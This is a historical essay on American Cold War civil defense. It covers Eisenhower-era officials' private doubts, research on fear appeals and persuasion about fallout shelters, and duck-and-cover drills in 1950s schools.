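Eleven days before the diary entry, Eisenhower had argued with his advisers about stockpiling raw materials, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). He asked them to imagine that the United States had won a thermonuclear war. With its ports in ruins, the country might be unable to import what it needed for three or four years, so he wanted to keep planning for a five-year supply. Charles Wilson, the Defense Secretary, did not want to spend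 $500 million on stockpiles when the money could buy weapons to prevent the war. Eisenhower kept the five-year target, though the Council gave priority to the first three years' worth.

At the same meeting he said that hardly anything after the first exchange of bombs could be realistically planned, but he still wanted supplies on hand for the aftermath. Nobody outside the room was meant to hear this, so it is hard to dismiss his interest in recovery as a show for the public.

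A copper stockpile helps a country's industry more directly than it helps its people. Eisenhower also wanted to use the purchases to trade away surplus crops and keep Chilean copper out of Soviet hands. Wilson complained that the Council had muddled together insurance against war, foreign policy and help for the domestic economy, though he considered all three sound aims. Civil defense probably had similarly mixed purposes.

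Eisenhower also took the prospect of panic seriously in private. Hagerty's *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary* records him saying, around the start of 1955, that police and firefighters could not cope with the panic and disaster in a bombed city. He wanted disciplined military reserves that could move in at once and keep order. This was before the summer when, by Oakes's account, the President and his advisers lost confidence. Oakes says they questioned parts of the program in 1953 and 1954 but still accepted its basic premises. The diary and the Cabinet minutes therefore show at most that the program became a deception, not that it began as one.

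### Is civil defense either impossible or unnecessary?

Oakes ends his 1993 article by arguing that civil defense is impossible whenever it is necessary. That argument, if correct, would make all this evidence almost unnecessary.

His example is the official booklet *Survival Under Atomic Attack*, which assumed that people could shower off radioactive material with plenty of hot water. The water would run only if people were working at the pumping station. Those workers would need open roads to get there, homes to come back to, some confidence that they would be paid, and enough calm to leave their families during a war. Without these things nobody could shower, but a society that still had them would already have survived and would not need civil defense.

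An attack would destroy some places and spare others, but the argument assumes that the country as a whole either works or doesn't. Oakes's own example of Wright City, Missouri, shows why this matters. During Operation Alert in 1956, its residents practiced receiving evacuees from St. Louis, 44 miles to the east. Local women registered the families and served them stew, and there was a first-aid tent. Oakes presents the scene as faintly absurd, but Wright City lay well beyond the blast of even a 10-megaton bomb on St. Louis, so the town could have provided the food and beds that people who got out of the city would need.

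Some measures work for a while without functioning institutions. A basement reduces the dose from fallout whether or not the pumping station is running, and a family with two weeks' water in jars can do without the tap. Oakes's problem applies again once the stored water runs out.

His argument is stronger for larger attacks. If 90 cities burned at once, Wright City might have thousands of strangers to feed and no deliveries coming. With enough bombs, too few undamaged places would be left to help the others, and the paradox would be close to true. Estimating how close the Soviet Union was to having that many bombs and the means to deliver them in 1956 requires evidence about its stockpile and bombers, not just logic.

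### Other explanations

Andrew Grossman, who wrote an early article on civil defense with Oakes, later put more weight on the growth of government. His *Neither Dead Nor Red* (2001) treats the program as part of building a Cold War state that could reach into schools, clubs and homes. On this view, officials managed feelings to help mobilize the country, and not only for deterrence. Dee Garrison's harsher *Bracing for Armageddon: Why Civil Defense Never Worked* (2006) presents the whole effort as a failure that leaders kept selling to the public until protest and disbelief wore it down.

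The government's concern for its own survival gives Garrison's charge some weight. Oakes notes that Washington expected families to protect themselves while it spent their taxes on protecting officials. The State Department's *Minutes of Cabinet Meeting* on the 1959 exercise describe a nearly finished underground site called High Point, the emergency duty station for 2,750 people. This weakens the claim that officials thought protection was impossible. They evidently thought it was possible for some people if the government paid for it, and they chose which people to protect. It also suggests a simpler reason why the Cabinet kept planning and discussing the exercises from 1955 to 1959, as the Eisenhower Library's *Cabinet Series* records. The exercises rehearsed moving the government out of Washington, and officials could believe in that part even if they had given up on the rest.

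Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, thinks historians have judged civil defense too narrowly, by whether it could have prevented deaths in a nuclear war. State and local organizations also used its money and volunteers to prepare for floods, fires and hurricanes. In North Carolina, the governor's programs involved citizens in planning for storms and air attack together. National leaders knowingly allowed this because it was hard to persuade a town council to support a program that was useful only in a nuclear war.

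These gains make it hard to say that the programs only shaped feelings, though they do not refute Oakes, whose subject is what Washington wanted. Roberts also suggests that so much of the work fell to local people partly because Eisenhower believed that civil defense was local by nature, and that no one could provide it for Atlanta from New York. Laura McEnaney has studied how the responsibility passed further down, to the household.

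Roberts's history of the earlier programs matters more for the question of motive, because it shows that governments openly used civil defense to influence feelings long before they had a nuclear deterrent to protect. During the First World War the Council of National Defense had the stated task of "stimulating civilian morale". In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt's aides designed an Office of Civilian Defense that combined propaganda and patriotism with practical defenses against air raids and support for mayors. Eleanor Roosevelt also wanted it to improve health and nutrition, which Fiorello LaGuardia, its first director, called "sissy stuff".

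Switzerland and Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, built shelters for a large part of their populations. Their governments may also have wanted to reassure people, but they had no threat of nuclear retaliation to make credible, so Oakes's reasoning from deterrence cannot explain the shelters.

Melissa Smith has challenged the view that British official advice was mere propaganda. In a 2010 article on the Home Office's scientific advisers, she showed that detailed research lay behind pamphlets the public later mocked. Sincere research can still produce bad advice, and ministers can use good research to reassure people about a policy they have privately given up on. But the scientists themselves were trying to find out what would keep people alive.

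### Which motives can anyone document?

American officials almost certainly used civil defense to influence how people felt. Peterson wrote that preventing panic was the key to everything else. Before Operation Alert in 1955, the White House set up a press center to control the news from the exercise. Network executives advised the White House to let television show the government working at its relocation sites, which they thought would be "most reassuring to the American people".

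The FCDA's budget requests show that protection was a real aim. The agency asked for shelter money in 1951, and it made its far larger proposal in December 1956, eleven months after Eisenhower's diary entry. If it had wanted only the appearance of protection, it could have made films, which cost far less than shelters. Much of the advice to families to look after themselves was what remained after Congress, and later Eisenhower, declined to pay for anything better.

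Oakes's thesis therefore fits the White House better than the FCDA. After June 1955 Eisenhower presided over campaigns that depicted life after an attack in a way he did not believe, and he turned down the shelters that might have made the depiction less false. But the gap between private and public views was narrower than Oakes suggests, since Peterson had already warned Congress against relying on big-city shelters. No official in the documents Oakes quotes proposes keeping up a useless program to maintain public support for deterrence. Oakes infers that motive because the campaigns continued, but habit, local politics and the hope of saving some people would also have kept them going.

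## How did the campaigns combine fear with instructions, and did they persuade?

Civil defense officials needed ordinary people to take part. The FCDA estimated that a working national system would take 17.5 million volunteers, about one American in nine. At the end of 1951 it had 1.9 million, according to Hattori's *Preparing for the "Next War"*, a study of civil defense under Truman. To close the gap, the agency set out to frighten people and then tell them how to help.

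Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger to make people act. It usually comes with an efficacy message, which tells people what to do, that it works and that they can do it. "Fallout can kill you" is the threat. "Thick earth walls will stop most of the radiation" is about response efficacy, or whether the action works, and "You can dig the shelter yourself in a few weekends" is about self-efficacy, or whether the listener can do it.

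### Alert America

In June 1951 the FCDA's advisory council called for "a campaign to alert America" and overcome public apathy. Surveys by the University of Michigan suggested that people lacked information and were not necessarily apathetic. In September 1950 many people were willing to take part in civil defense, but a third had heard no details about it. In a later survey, almost half had not heard that their local authorities were recruiting.

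The campaign began touring in 1952 with three convoys. Each had ten 30-foot trailers, according to National Archives captions on Google Arts & Culture. Millard Caldwell, the head of the FCDA, called the tour "Paul Revere on Wheels". CONELRAD's *Atomic Cheesecake* (2010) puts the attendance at about a million people in eight months. Scheibach's history of the tour, *Alert America!*, counts more than eighty stops, in the cities that planners thought an enemy was most likely to bomb.

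The most frightening exhibit dramatized an attack on a typical American city. Visitors watched the city turn into burning rubble, with sound effects and a commentary. According to The American Legion's *Our Korean War Story* (2022), signs suggested that "City X" might be the first target. Other displays covered firebombs, germs, poison gas and sabotage. Hattori argues that this mixture shows civil defense workers still imagined something like the Second World War with atomic bombs added.

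Other parts of the show aimed to reassure and instruct. One section displayed peaceful uses of atomic energy on the farm, in the home and in the factory. Another explained what citizens should do to protect themselves and their families, and how to join the local civil defense organization. According to Wyoming Public Media's *Be Alert America* (2024), the dramatized attack was meant to get people to volunteer.

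The recommended action did not match the threat very well. A person who has just watched a city burn wants to know how to survive such an attack, and joining the warden service was at best a partial answer. Volunteers who survived the explosion would mostly be helping other people afterward.

The tour was also too small for its task. Even if all of the million visitors had signed up, the FCDA would still have been more than 14 million volunteers short. Printed advice could reach far more people, and the agency published over 55 million pamphlets and booklets in 1951 alone.

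### *Survival Under Atomic Attack*

The best-known booklet of the period was *Survival Under Atomic Attack*, which the National Security Resources Board first issued in 1950. It was much less frightening than the convoys. Its writers told readers early on that they could live through an atomic raid without special clothing or training, and then gave them odds:

- Within half a mile of the explosion, about 1 person in 10 would survive.
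- Between half a mile and a mile, the chances were even.
- Between a mile and a mile and a half, about 15 people in 100 would die.
- Between a mile and a half and two miles, 2 or 3 in 100 would die.

These figures are both frightening and reassuring. Nine deaths out of ten is terrible, but most people in a large city live more than a mile from any given point, so most readers could work out that they would probably survive.

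The booklet ended with six rules. Readers should try to get behind or under something solid, drop flat, bury their faces in their arms, stay indoors for a while afterward, avoid food and water from open containers, and not start rumors. The last rule, which came with a warning that a single rumor might set off a deadly panic, reflected the officials' own worry about panic.

Nearly anyone could follow these rules at no cost, just as children could follow the advice in the school film *Duck and Cover*, so the booklet was strong on self-efficacy. It was weaker on response efficacy, because readers had to trust that lying face down would make much difference against an atomic bomb.

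### Why fear can backfire

In January 1953, Janis and Feshbach reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (1953) that a more frightening message was less persuasive, though most people at the time would probably have guessed the opposite. They gave 200 Connecticut high school students a questionnaire about their health, and a week later played three groups different versions of a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. A fourth group served as a control. All three versions contained the same facts and the same advice about brushing, but one emphasized pain and disease, one mentioned the dangers more soberly, and one hardly mentioned them.

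Students found the frightening lecture the most interesting but also disliked it the most. A week later, the mildest lecture had changed brushing habits the most, and the frightening one had produced no significant change. Students who had heard the mildest lecture were also the least swayed when the experimenters presented an argument against it. Janis and Feshbach suggested that the advice had not relieved all the tension the frightening lecture aroused, so students dealt with the rest by ignoring the danger or playing it down.

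The experiment became famous, but its result is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Wahrman (1963), in *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals*, points out that the strong lecture came with eleven gruesome photographs while the mild one used X-rays and pictures of healthy teeth, so nobody can tell whether the fear or the images made the difference. Janis and Feshbach reanalyzed their data in 1954 and found that the effect came from students who were anxious in everyday life.

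Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, cite later experiments in which more fear made messages more persuasive, made them less persuasive, or made no difference, and they describe many theories proposed to explain these conflicting results. Some researchers thought that moderate fear works best, because people ignore a mild warning and avoid thinking about a terrifying one. Oakes believed civil defense officials were aiming for a similar level of fear.

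Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightening message sets off two processes at once. In danger control, people look for a way to deal with the danger. In fear control, they try to get rid of the fear, for instance by thinking about something else. Boster and Mongeau object that Leventhal never specified when one process would outweigh the other, so his theory was compatible with any result.

Ronald Rogers was more definite. In 1975 he proposed that three beliefs multiply together to produce the motivation to protect oneself:

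motivation = how bad the event would be × how likely it is × how well the recommended action works

Because the factors are multiplied, motivation is zero if any one of them is zero. Someone who believes that a nuclear attack is quite likely and would be horrific, but that shelters are useless, has no motivation to build one, and making the attack sound worse would not change that.

In 1992 Kim Witte combined the two ideas in the extended parallel process model. People who see little threat ignore the message. If the threat seems serious, their response depends on efficacy, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. People who think that the advice works and that they can follow it try to control the danger. Those who doubt either point try to control their fear by avoiding the message, minimizing the threat or rejecting what they have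 heard.

In Witte's model, extra fear may make people who doubt the advice even less likely to follow it, whereas Rogers's formula predicts only that the extra fear will have no effect. Witte's more worrying prediction might apply to the fatalistic Americans whom Eisenhower's 1956 panel described.

### Testing the theories on fallout shelters

In the early 1960s researchers at Michigan State University ran several experiments about shelters, some of them for the Office of Civil Defense. In one of the experiments, his master's thesis, Wahrman played a six-minute tape to 96 students in four groups of 24 and kept another 15 as a control group. On the tape an actor played "Dr. Barnes", an expert from a fictitious research center, who recommended community fallout shelters. One version mentioned the dangers of radiation 20 times, including bone cancer, vomiting and death, while the other kept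 such mentions to a minimum. Two groups heard their tape once, and the other two heard it twice, a week apart.

Neither tape changed attitudes to shelters much. Wahrman measured these attitudes on a scale from 0 to 32, a week after the last tape and again three weeks later, and no group's average differed significantly from that of the controls. Scores rose by about 2 points by the last test among students who heard the frightening tape once, and fell by about 1 among those who heard the mild tape once. But this pattern did not hold among students who heard a tape twice, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

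The trouble was that the frightening tape had not frightened people any more than the mild one. It had done so in a trial run with other students, when 20 out of 40 said it made them anxious, compared with 1 out of 25 for the mild tape. In the experiment itself the two versions produced about the same anxiety. Boster and Mongeau give a formula that shows why this matters. In the simpler theories,

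correlation between frightening content and persuasion = (correlation between frightening content and felt fear) × (correlation between felt fear and persuasion)

If the first term on the right is close to zero, the answer will be too, whatever the second term is. We can therefore learn very little from Wahrman's results about whether fear persuades. They suggest, though, that it is hard to make nuclear war more frightening by adding details. Wahrman remarked that merely mentioning some subjects, such as death or cancer, may be enough to make an audience tense.

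His more useful finding is that the students who were not persuaded resisted mainly by doubting the facts. He had asked them whether the speaker was biased or inexpert, whether the predictions had a secure basis in fact, and whether the subject affected them personally. Their doubt was reasonable, since no country had been through a nuclear war and no expert could point to a shelter that had saved anyone in one.

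In a 1965 paper summarized in Florida International University's *The Use Of Fear Appeals*, Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller studied the effect of who was speaking. They played a taped interview in favor of community shelters to 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan. The frightening version had 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's husband, wife or children. Some listeners were told that the speaker was a professor of nuclear research, and others that he was a high school student who had learned about the subject for a term paper.

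The frightening version changed attitudes more than the mild one, and made listeners significantly more anxious, only when they thought they were hearing the professor. When they thought the speaker was the student, the two versions changed attitudes equally. People may need to trust a speaker before the speaker can scare them. If so, distrust would weaken the threat as well as the advice.

### Can a distrusted source persuade anyone?

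In *The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance*, Greenberg and Miller studied for the Office of Civil Defense how people respond to messages from sources with low credibility, meaning sources they consider inexpert or untrustworthy. The office could expect part of any large audience to distrust it, and it wanted to know what to do about those people.

Three of the four experiments used an article or interview in favor of building schools underground, where they could double as shelters. In the first, 45 parents and other adults in a small Michigan town read the article. About half also read that it came from a sales brochure by men recently indicted for unethical business practices. On a scale from 8 to 40, these readers averaged 23.9, compared with 27.1 for those who knew nothing about the source. Greenberg and Miller call the difference significant, but their reported test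 statistic, 1.56, is just below the 1.645 their test requires.

A third of the people who read about the indictment still rated the source "quite trustworthy". Greenberg and Miller found this repeatedly and concluded that people give a stranger the benefit of the doubt.

The last experiment, with 86 members of two parent-teacher associations, used the professor and the student again. This time the student's father owned a construction company that had contracts with the Office of Civil Defense and wanted to build the schools. Some listeners learned who was speaking before the interview, and others only at the end. Average attitudes, on the same scale, were as follows:

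| Speaker | Introduced before the interview | Introduced after it |
|---|---|---|
| Professor of nuclear research | 30.4 | 27.7 |
| High school student | 21.3 | 28.0 |

People who heard no interview averaged 20.3. Listeners who knew from the start that they were hearing the student ended up with about the same opinion. When the introduction came at the end, the student did as well as the professor. However, the table covers only 27 of the 68 listeners, because Greenberg and Miller left out everyone who did not rate the speaker as they had intended. Dropping people based on their answers can create differences that were not there before. The comparison with people who heard no interview is more reliable because it includes all 35 people who heard the student, who averaged 25.7.

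Greenberg and Miller advised the office to release a message even if some of the audience would distrust its source, as long as the message was good. If the office doubted its own credibility, it should identify itself at the end or, where possible, not at all. The advice follows from the data, but it would be risky for a government, because an official who hides where a pamphlet came from may later need the same people to believe a siren. Greenberg and Miller also admit that people are harder to persuade on subjects they have already thought about, and underground schools were an unfamiliar idea.

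### What happened when the pamphlet came in the mail

Outside the laboratory, people can throw a message away. In December 1961 researchers interviewed 149 people in Boston, Lansing, Minneapolis, Oklahoma City and Santa Monica about shelters, radiation and war. They mailed each person the government's pamphlet *Fallout Protection* in May 1962 and reinterviewed 105 of them in June. *Civil Defense Belief Patterns* (MacLean, Danbury and colleagues, 1963) reports on the people whose beliefs changed most.

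Twenty-seven people changed their beliefs about shelters and radiation considerably. Five had read the whole pamphlet, six had read part of it, five had not read it, and eleven did not remember receiving it. As a group, they came to believe more strongly that civil defense was the government's job. They also seemed to know somewhat more about civil defense and were more pessimistic about it. These trends were much the same among readers and nonreaders, so the pamphlet probably did not cause them.

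The five people who read the whole government pamphlet on fallout became more favorable to shelters and showed the clearest gains in knowledge. But five people are too few to prove that the pamphlet persuaded them, and people who finish such a pamphlet may already have been warming to shelters. Support fell among the eleven people who had strongly favored shelters in December, seven of whom had not read the pamphlet.

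Events may have mattered more than anything in the mail. Of the twenty-one people whose beliefs about war and peace changed most, twelve had become less inclined to agree that war with Russia was getting closer every day, and only two had become more inclined. The researchers had picked their original sample for its variety of opinions, so these proportions do not apply to the country as a whole.

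In an earlier report in the series, based on the same interviews, MacLean, Danbury and Talbott (1963) had people sort 47 possible sources of information about shelters from most to least trusted, and found five patterns. In the most common one, people trusted President Kennedy first, then civil defense officials in nearly the order of their rank, and put their next-door neighbors last. A second group preferred their spouses, friends and religious leaders, though they also trusted Kennedy and the local civil defense director. One small group trusted the federal director but not a civil defense pamphlet. Another trusted the pamphlet but not the director, and had most faith in the head of a campaign against nuclear testing. No single spokesman would have been trusted by all five groups, but Kennedy would have come close.

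### What people felt and what they did

In April 1952 Truman told Congress that over two million people had volunteered for civil defense, which he called "not nearly enough" (Truman Library, 1952). He was sending Congress the FCDA's report on its first year, and Alert America had been touring for only about three months, so the figure is little evidence of the tour's effect. By 1956, Eisenhower's panel estimated that at most 3 percent of Americans had any significant involvement in civil defense.

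A lack of fear does not explain this. Kontos compiled surveys from 1946 to 1964 in *Threat Perception and Civil Defense* (1965). In the summer of 1964, a fairly quiet time, 44 percent of Americans said they worried "a great deal" or "some" about a nuclear attack. People generally expected an enemy to bomb their own city, and six in ten rated their chances of survival as bad.

Worried people were more likely than others to volunteer and to favor shelters. But people with a realistic idea of what the weapons could do volunteered more readily than people who exaggerated it, which is roughly what one would expect from Witte's model. The surveys cannot show whether volunteers had realistic ideas before they joined, since they also received training that would have corrected their ideas.

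Preparation at home seems to have been just as limited. Kontos found only a slight increase in protective behavior during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though the danger was as vivid as any exhibit could make it. People generally felt there was very little anyone could do. They did think a fallout shelter would improve their chances, so the campaigns or the news had convinced them of that. But they were unclear about what a shelter was for and worried about what it would not stop.

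### What do newer studies say about fear?

The largest analysis described in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) pooled experiments from 127 articles, with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals generally worked, and there was no evidence that they backfired. They worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once. This last finding helps explain the FCDA's difficulty, because volunteer wardens had to turn up repeatedly.

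Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which means that about 62 percent of the people who got the more frightening message were more willing to act than the average person in the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50 percent. The effect was 0.35 when the message included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when it didn't.

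Statements that the action is easy made no difference, which counts against Witte's model. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a more skeptical review of six earlier analyses, concluded nearly the opposite, that people's confidence in their own ability matters most. The two papers may have measured different things. Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what the messages said, and telling people that something is easy may not convince them. They cite an earlier analysis of studies that did change people's beliefs. In those studies, the effect was 0.38 when only belief that the action works rose, and 0.98 when people's confidence in themselves rose as well.

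*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found that strong fear combined with a strong efficacy message changes behavior the most. But in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a trial of a course on preventing disease, adding coping advice did not significantly increase people's intention to change, though the trial may have been too small to detect the effect.

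Most of this research is about health, and about half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were aged 18 to 22. The effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society. Those topics are probably closer to nuclear war, because one person's precautions do little to remove the danger. Many studies also measure only what people say they intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found just one that measured behavior. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus did not lead more people to get vaccinated.

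### Threat, efficacy or trust?

The campaigns failed even though, by the early 1960s, Americans knew that nuclear war would be terrible and expected it to reach them. Showing them more burning cities would have added little to their sense of the threat.

Distrust played some part, but probably not the main one at that time. Most of the people MacLean and his colleagues interviewed trusted the President and at least some civil defense officials, and Greenberg and Miller's listeners were ready to believe almost anyone with a good argument. Wahrman's unpersuaded students objected more to the predictions than to the man making them.

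The campaigns were weakest on response efficacy. They repeatedly told people that preparation worked, which Bigsby and Albarracín say is the right thing to include, but many did not believe it. People had some reason for doubt, because the odds in *Survival Under Atomic Attack* applied to an atomic bomb, and after 1954 anyone who read a newspaper knew there were much bigger bombs.

Kontos thought the government should give clearer information, presenting fallout as the specific danger and the fallout shelter as the protection against it. This might well have persuaded more people, but the government would also have had to admit that the shelter did not protect against blast, when most of the public expected to be bombed directly.

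## What did duck-and-cover drills teach schoolchildren?

Pupils had to follow their teacher's civil defense instructions, whereas adults could throw a pamphlet away. City school systems started atomic drills on their own soon after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago held drills monthly or every two weeks before the FCDA existed, according to History News Network's *Duck and Cover*. At random moments, a teacher would order "Drop!" and the children would crouch and bury their faces.

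Los Angeles school superintendent Alexander Stoddard sent a letter home with every pupil so that the children's stories would not frighten their parents. Drills would be a regular part of the 1950–51 school year, repeated so often "that immediate response will become a habit", as TIME's *Education Just in Case* quotes him.

### How schools ran the drills

The procedure depended on how much warning the school got. *Civil Defense in Schools* (1952), a Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) manual for principals, uses "red alert" to mean that an attack on the area is imminent. On this signal, teachers would lead their classes quietly to assigned places in a basement or inside corridor, carrying roll books to check that nobody was missing. The planners allowed six square feet for an older child and about half that for a small one. If a bomb went off without warning, everyone would drop to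 the floor, get under a desk or table and face away from the windows. The FCDA wanted children to practice this until it became "a reflex action". Only the drop to the floor was "duck and cover", though people now use the phrase for both procedures.

The manual also covers what would happen afterward. Each school should have two stretcher teams for every 100 students, made up of "strong, husky boys". Older boys might go out on bicycles to find out which homes could still take their children back.

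The FCDA suggested announcing the first few drills, to avoid upsetting younger children, and holding later ones without warning. Teachers were also supposed to keep children occupied in the shelter. In Detroit they sang songs and played records, and a teacher in Newton, Massachusetts, turned the school's bomb shelter into a "reading den", according to *How ‘Duck-and-Cover’ Drills Channeled America’s Cold War Anxiety* (Pruitt, 2019).

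Some schools also issued identification tags. New York City spent $159,000 on 2.5 million of them. The FCDA recommended metal as the "most indestructible" material but didn't explain why the tags had to be indestructible. Because children liked to swap tags, the agency also wanted parents to sew or ink names and addresses onto their children's underwear. In an attack, the tags would have helped return lost children to their families and identify bodies, and some former pupils remember that theirs gave the family's religion. Carol Bergman, who went to school in New York, recalls in a memoir in Consequence Forum that the tags came out each October and that her teacher cheerfully suggested dressing up as soldiers for Halloween.

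### Bert the Turtle

In 1951 the FCDA hired Archer Productions, a New York advertising firm, to make a film for schools. According to Living History Farm's *Duck & Cover*, the producers had not heard of "duck and cover" drills until an administrator at a private school in McLean, Virginia, mentioned them. The film, *Duck and Cover*, runs about nine minutes. According to the Oregon History Project's *Duck and Cover, Civil Defense Pamphlet*, it opened in January 1952 with the Alert America tour and reached schools that March with the National Education Association's endorsement.

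The film *Duck and Cover* opens with a cartoon in which Bert, a turtle in a helmet, walks down a road while a monkey in a tree dangles a lit explosive near him. Bert pulls himself into his shell, and the blast destroys the monkey and the tree but leaves him unharmed. A chorus sings that he "never got hurt" because he knew what to do. The Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) was much more cautious with school principals, telling them that a school program "cannot provide absolute protection".

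Then real children appear. The narrator compares the bomb to dangers they already know, such as fires, car accidents and a bad sunburn, and tells them to duck when they see the flash. Pupils get under their desks or crouch along a hallway, covering their faces and the backs of their necks. The film plays the sound of a siren and explains what to do if no grown-ups are nearby. A boy called Tony jumps off his bicycle when the flash comes and lies down beside a low wall. Children duck on a school bus, a family hides under its picnic blanket and a farmer dives off his tractor. At the end Bert asks what everyone should do, and unseen children shout the answer.

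The film also teaches children to ask the nearest adult where to shelter and always to obey civil defense workers. Children therefore had to follow orders, but also to act alone and instantly if nobody was there to give them. The Federal Civil Defense Administration's *Interim Civil Defense Instructions for Schools and Colleges* (1951), a bulletin for administrators, lists both self-reliance and obedience among the qualities schools should instill, along with some "mental conditioning to face the risk for which there is no sure defense".

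The filmmakers were trying to warn children without frightening them. The *New York Times*, quoted in Mental Floss' *Classroom Cold War*, noted in 1952 that the film had "no explosion scenes or shots of death or destruction". After the flash, a man in a helmet helps Tony up, and Tony rides away. A child could easily conclude that the danger lasts a few seconds and that life then goes on as before.

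Millions of children saw *Duck and Cover* in the 1950s, according to the Library of Congress (2024). A trade magazine of the period, *Educational Screen & Audio-Visual Guide*, reported that more than 7,000 prints of the FCDA's eight official films were reaching 15 million people a year. *Duck and Cover* was presumably one of the eight, but the 15 million included adults. The Library of Congress says the FCDA paid for the film, whereas the magazine reported that private companies financed the official films and sold the prints.

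### Why schools went along

At least one state required schools to hold drills by law. But the historian JoAnne Brown argued in 1988 that teachers and administrators did more than the federal government to bring civil defense into the classroom. The early drills in the big cities and the example of the school in McLean support this view.

Schools also had something to gain. The FCDA based the 1951 bulletin's advice on questions from hundreds of educators, and one of the fifteen topics was how to pay for civil defense. The bulletin advised educators to win priority for civil defense spending and, when asking for money, to show that it would serve many purposes. Another topic was how to make this spending meet ordinary school needs. Administrators could tell the public that civil defense would bring "better community relations" and a richer curriculum, as well as save lives. Teachers who studied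 civil defense might earn credit on the salary scale.

This does not show that schools held drills to get money. The same bulletin warned them not to stockpile supplies or try to outspend their neighbors. Many administrators were probably both worried about the children and short of funds.

Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) officials also saw children as "a sly means" of educating adults, according to *Civil Defense is YOUR Job!* (Gregory, 2019), a thesis on civil defense programs for the young. In its manual for principals, the FCDA called pupils "public relations agents" who needed guidance to prevent "distorted and undesirable reporting". One sample letter to parents read, "If you are calm, they will be calm." Parents were not to telephone or come to the school during an alert, because hundreds of anxious parents could block the roads and tie up the telephone lines.

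These documents are among the clearest evidence of emotion management in American civil defense. In 1951 the FCDA told administrators to "play down fear stimuli", and it wanted parents "conditioned" to rely on the school's plan. But it also told schools to take physical precautions that would not have calmed anyone, such as removing unnecessary glass, clearing the stairways and keeping children off the top floor.

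### Were the children frightened?

Hardly anyone studied what the drills taught children at the time. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) found that most research on young people and nuclear war dated from the early 1960s or from after 1980, so it missed the years when the drills were new. A later review by Skeen and Paguio, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, noted how little research covered young children, the main audience for Bert the Turtle.

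The surviving evidence from the early 1950s is mostly anecdotal, often from people with a point to make, and the differing accounts could each be true of some children. A superintendent assured parents that the vast majority of children had "reacted magnificently". Mrs. W. H. Melish, a minister's wife in Brooklyn who organized a parents' committee against the drills, asked in a letter whether the reader's child was "waking up in terror". Newspapers described children playing duck and cover instead of cops and robbers, with one child wailing like a siren while the others looked for a wall. A high school student in White Plains, New York, reported that the class had "laughed hysterically" at the film.

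The first studies dealt with nuclear war or shelters, not drills. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reports answers from 311 children aged 10 to 17 in and around New York. The researchers asked what the world might be like in ten years and deliberately did not mention war, but 70 percent of the children brought up war or peace. The share was 39 percent in most of the poorest groups and 100 percent among the upper middle class, perhaps because poorer children had more immediate worries.

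Escalona, a psychologist, was convinced that the nuclear threat was harming children's development, but warned against drawing general conclusions from the survey, even about New York. Some of the answers also date from October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. In advice to parents that TIME reported, Escalona said that telling a preschool child "this is a drill, not an air raid" is not enough and that a bedtime story may help more.

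Bradley Greenberg, one of the researchers who tested distrusted sources for the Office of Civil Defense, came closer to finding out what pupils had learned. Greenberg (1966), in *The Development of Values and Beliefs in Young Americans Toward Fallout Shelters*, analyzed essays by 327 pupils on what they knew about shelters:

| Pupils | Favorable to fallout shelters | Favorable to civil defense |
|---|---|---|
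| Eighth graders | 71% | 93% |
| Twelfth graders | 49% | 68% |
| Below-average ability | 77% | 89% |
| Above-average ability | 38% | 73% |

One twelfth grader wrote that everyone learns what to do in a nuclear attack, but in a real one people would "panic and forget everything". The older pupils had been in elementary school in the 1950s, so any confidence they gained there had not lasted very well. But the sample was small and from one area, and Greenberg did not ask who had taken part in drills. Older and more able pupils may simply have known more about the weapons.

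Children could also become afraid of nuclear war without drills. Beardslee cites national surveys of boys in their last year of high school. In 1976, 7 percent said they often worried about nuclear war. By 1982, 31 percent did, though only some schools still held drills. The fear people remember from the 1950s may likewise have come from the news or their parents.

Adults' later memories of the drills are much more dramatic than the records made at the time. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, told Pruitt that people who recall the drills today "talk about being terrified by them". Bergman remembers rushing home in a panic. Another woman recalled in 1984 that she had been scared but had also felt that "somebody was doing something that might save me". Dee Garrison argues that the drills later drew pupils and their parents into antinuclear protest.

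These memories are good evidence that the drills frightened some children, but they cannot show how many. People who were merely bored have less to tell, and everyone has since learned about hydrogen bombs and heard the jokes about the drills. In the comments on *Duck and Cover All Over Again* (Wellerstein, 2012), one reader wondered whether so many people remember the drills because they did them or because the drills have become a collective memory. Wellerstein guessed that the drills were very common, but did not know how often schools held them.

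### From drill to punchline

The White Plains class was ahead of its time. History News Network attributes much of the later mockery of the drills to the satire of the early 1960s, above all Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). By then the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of more than 50 megatons, which made sheltering under a school desk seem absurd.

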